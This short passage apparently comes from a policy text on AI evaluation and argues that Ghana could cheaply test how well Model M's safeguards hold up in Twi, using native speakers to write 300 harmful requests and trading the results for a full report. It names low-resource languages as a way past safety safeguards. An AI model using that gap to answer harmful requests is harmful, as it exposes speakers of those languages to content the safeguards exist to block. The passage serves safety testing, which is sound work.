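Some tests need local knowledge that the large institutes lack. Model M's ability to break into a network hardly depends on the country, but its safeguards might work well in English and fail in Twi, one of Ghana's main languages. The joint tests in ten languages found such differences. Ghana could have native speakers write 300 harmful requests and judge the answers, for a small fraction of the price of a full evaluation. The American centre would probably want to see those results, so Ghana could offer them in exchange for the full report.
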